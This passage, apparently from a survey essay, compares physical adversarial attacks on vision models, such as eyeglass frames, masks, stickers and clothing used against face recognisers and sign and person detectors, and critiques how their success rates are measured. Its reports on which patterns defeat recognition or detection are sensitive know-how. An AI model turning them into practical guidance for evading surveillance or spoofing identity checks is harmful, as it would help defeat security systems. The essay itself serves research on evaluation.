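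However, different people can use the same dodging pattern. When VGGFace compared embeddings instead of choosing from a fixed list of names, one pattern for the frames worked on all 20 faces in every group. This may be because a face then only has to stop matching its stored photograph, whereas a classifier with a fixed list has to rank another name first. Zolfi and colleagues' printed mask also worked for nearly all its wearers. For impersonation, *FACESEC* described finding an effective shared pattern as an open problem in 2021.

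### Whether impersonation is harder than hiding

Sharif and colleagues expected dodging to be easier than impersonation, because dodging succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong name. *FACESEC* tested both on the same five face classifiers, and its results support this. When the attacker had full access to the network, eyeglass frames achieved dodging in 98% to 100% of photographs and impersonation in 58% to 99%. When the attacker knew neither the network's design nor its training data, dodging worked in 3% to 23% of photographs and impersonation in at most 2%.

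Attacks on objects show the same gap between causing any error and causing a chosen one. In the random-crop test of the RP2 stickers, GTSRB-CNN gave a wrong label every time but the chosen label only 60% of the time. For LISA-CNN, the figures were 90% and 70%. Eykholt and colleagues also put a sticker on a coffee mug. Inception v3 mislabelled the mug in all 14 photographs but gave the intended label, cash machine, in only ten. Much of the difficulty of impersonation therefore comes from aiming at one particular output.

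However, impersonating a particular person can require a much more precise attack than making a sign read as a particular wrong label. LISA-CNN had 17 labels, so a wrong label picked at random would match the attacker's choice one time in 16. *FACESEC* tested recognisers that compare embeddings, with the threshold set so that they would accept one stranger in 1,000 as a given person. An optimised pattern does far better than chance, but these odds give a rough idea of how precise it has to be.

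The success of impersonation also depends on who is being impersonated. Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, used ordinary decorative stickers and searched only for the best place and angle on the face. In their main test, on face classifiers, they tried to impersonate whoever the network already ranked as the second most likely match. Dodging worked in 43% to 82% of photographs and impersonation in 30% to 51%, depending on the sticker, the network and the dataset.

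In one of their tests, where FaceNet looked for the most similar stored face, the gap between dodging (43% to 49%) and impersonation (42% to 47%) almost disappeared. This makes sense if the target was again the runner-up. Without a threshold, a face that isn't matched to the right person must be matched to someone else, most likely the runner-up.

None of these studies compares impersonation with hiding from a person detector on the same wearers. Impersonation seems harder because it has to match one specific identity, but hiding is not always the easiest goal, since a single remaining detection box reveals the object. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), which attacks traffic signs with fluorescent ink, reports success rates in low light of at least 87.81% for hiding a sign and above 98.31% for making a model misclassify one.

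### How stable the conditions for face attacks are

Eykholt and colleagues wrote that Sharif and colleagues' glasses had worked in "relatively stable physical conditions", with little variation in pose, distance, angle or lighting. They presented road signs as a harder environment. Their description of the 2016 experiment is fair, since the wearers stayed indoors at a fixed distance from the camera. But their own RP2 tests were easier than they implied, because cropping the signs by hand removed much of the effect of distance.

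A face recognition system does something similar automatically when it aligns each face and shrinks it to a standard size. In this respect, it is more like a sign classifier than a sign detector, which has to find the sign at whatever size it appears.

The claim also no longer describes face attacks in general. Sharif and colleagues designed their 2019 eyeglass frames to work in different lighting and from different angles, and report an average impersonation rate of about 70%, compared with 31% for earlier methods. Later tests of masks and forehead patches also used video of people walking.

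Distances in metres also exaggerate the difference, because a face is smaller than a stop sign. A stop sign is about 76 centimetres high and a face about 20, so with the same camera, a face 3.2 metres away looks as tall as a stop sign 12.2 metres (40 feet) away, the longest distance in the RP2 lab test. The drive-by videos began at 76 metres, which is equivalent to about 20 metres for a face. Eykholt and colleagues also accounted for size when they photographed their coffee mug from no more than 32 inches (81 centimetres), because it is much smaller than a sign.

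Some of the stability comes from the task itself. Someone who wants to unlock another person's phone has to hold it close and look at the camera, as the owner would, so a test with a cooperative subject at short range is realistic. The same test is much less realistic for someone trying to avoid recognition by a camera that searches a crowd, because the attacker doesn't control the distance or angle. The same is true of an attack on a sign that a car is approaching.

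Other limits come from how researchers design their studies, which they could change. Wang, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on physical face attacks. They cite 26 works for tests in controlled laboratory settings and only four for tests of complete systems in uncontrolled conditions. Researchers could recruit more volunteers, film them from farther away or include plain glasses as a control. Any experiment on faces would still have to deal with the curved surface, the stored photographs and the need for someone to wear the pattern.

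### Why the headline percentages cannot be ranked

Three earlier experiments had similar success rates but measured different things. The rate for RP2's abstract stickers was 84.8%, the share of 33 hand-cropped frames from two drives that a classifier labelled "Speed Limit 45". For Zhou and colleagues' clothes it was 86.2%, the average share of frames in which YOLO v3 missed someone filmed steeply from above. For the glasses used to make a man pass as Milla Jovovich it was 87.87%, the share of photographs, all of one man in one session, in which a network trained to recognise ten people ranked her as the most likely match.

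Thresholds further complicate the comparison. A stricter threshold makes hiding and dodging easier but impersonation and fake signs harder, so a success rate for hiding at a threshold of 0.7 is barely comparable to one for impersonation at 0.7. The hiding threshold also applies to a detector's confidence, while the impersonation threshold applies to the similarity between two embeddings.

The rule for combining frames into a decision matters even more. Suppose a pattern works in 80% of frames and a camera records ten independent frames. If a single detection raises the alarm, the wearer escapes only $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, of the time. If the system must recognise the wearer in at least seven frames, the wearer escapes 99.9% of the time. Real frames are not independent, but published results show the same effect. Zhou and colleagues' clothes and Zolfi and colleagues' fabric mask both worked in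 most frames. However, the clothes hid the wearer in every frame in fewer than half of the videos, while the mask hid 29 of 30 people under a seven-in-ten rule.

The rates also depend on what would have happened without the adversarial pattern. A mask with random colours defeated Zolfi and colleagues' system in almost half of the frames, whereas the detector in the ShapeShifter drive-by tests never missed the ordinary stop sign. A more useful figure is the effect of the pattern itself:

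$$E = P(\text{success}\mid\text{adversarial pattern}) - P(\text{success}\mid\text{control pattern})$$

For the fabric mask, $E$ is 49 percentage points per frame when the control is a mask with random colours, but only 23 to 25 when the control is a mask printed with another person's lower face. The first control is for measuring what the optimisation adds to an ordinary mask and the second for measuring what it adds to a simple disguise, so even $E$ needs a control that matches the question.

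Attacks look stronger when they are tested on weak models. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) recommends testing new sign attacks on a broader range of models, including more robust general-purpose ones. This would also help with face attacks, because results vary so much between FaceNet and ArcFace.

### Tests of faces and objects under one protocol

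The sticker study by Wei and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison, because it used the same search method on faces and traffic signs. On stored photographs of Chinese roads, a sticker fooled a YOLO detector 83.5% of the time, slightly above the best dodging rate on faces. But an attack on a sign counted as a success if the detector either missed the sign or mislabeled it, whereas a sticker on a face had to leave the eyes and mouth uncovered, and the face had to pass face detection and a check that it belonged to a live person.

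The physical tests of faces and signs differed even more. Nine volunteers turned their heads while wearing a sticker, and the attack worked in 82% to 98% of frames, depending on the person and the network. These rates are higher than those on stored photographs, perhaps because the researchers report results for only some of the volunteers and chose sticker placements that had already worked digitally. The sign tests used easier conditions. The researchers show example pictures of two signs from about 1 and 3 metres away, at angles of up to 20 degrees, and give no success rate.

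Other comparisons are incomplete. *PADetBench* (2024) tests 23 attacks, including RP2, ShapeShifter and AdvCaT, on vehicles, people and traffic signs under the same controlled conditions, but it includes no attacks on faces. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) covers only faces, using 3D face models to test different patches under repeatable conditions. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, reviewed 94 attacks across all these targets and called for standard benchmarks and evaluation criteria. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik tested the same defences on faces and signs, but only with classifiers and stored images.

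A physical test could compare these attacks using one camera and one path. Volunteers would walk towards the camera from 20 metres away, and a cart would carry a stop sign along the same route. The researchers would run a person detector, a face recogniser and a sign detector on the footage, and a sign classifier on automatically cropped images from it. Each target would appear with an adversarial pattern, with a control pattern of the same size, and with no pattern. The researchers would compare results by the object's size in the image, because a face and a sign at the same distance are not equally visible.

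Each approach would count as one trial, with frames combined by the same rule for every system. For hiding and dodging, the researchers would set the thresholds so that every system missed the control equally often, perhaps in 5% of approaches. For impersonation and chosen labels, they would match how often the control produced the chosen output by accident in each system. The attackers would need the same access and computing budget for every model. With 100 approaches per pattern, the margin of error for a success rate near 50% would be about 10 percentage points.

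Such a test would compare how easily printed patterns fool the models, but not how dangerous the patterns are in use. A phone may need a much stricter threshold than a person detector, and matching their error rates would move at least one of them away from its normal setting.
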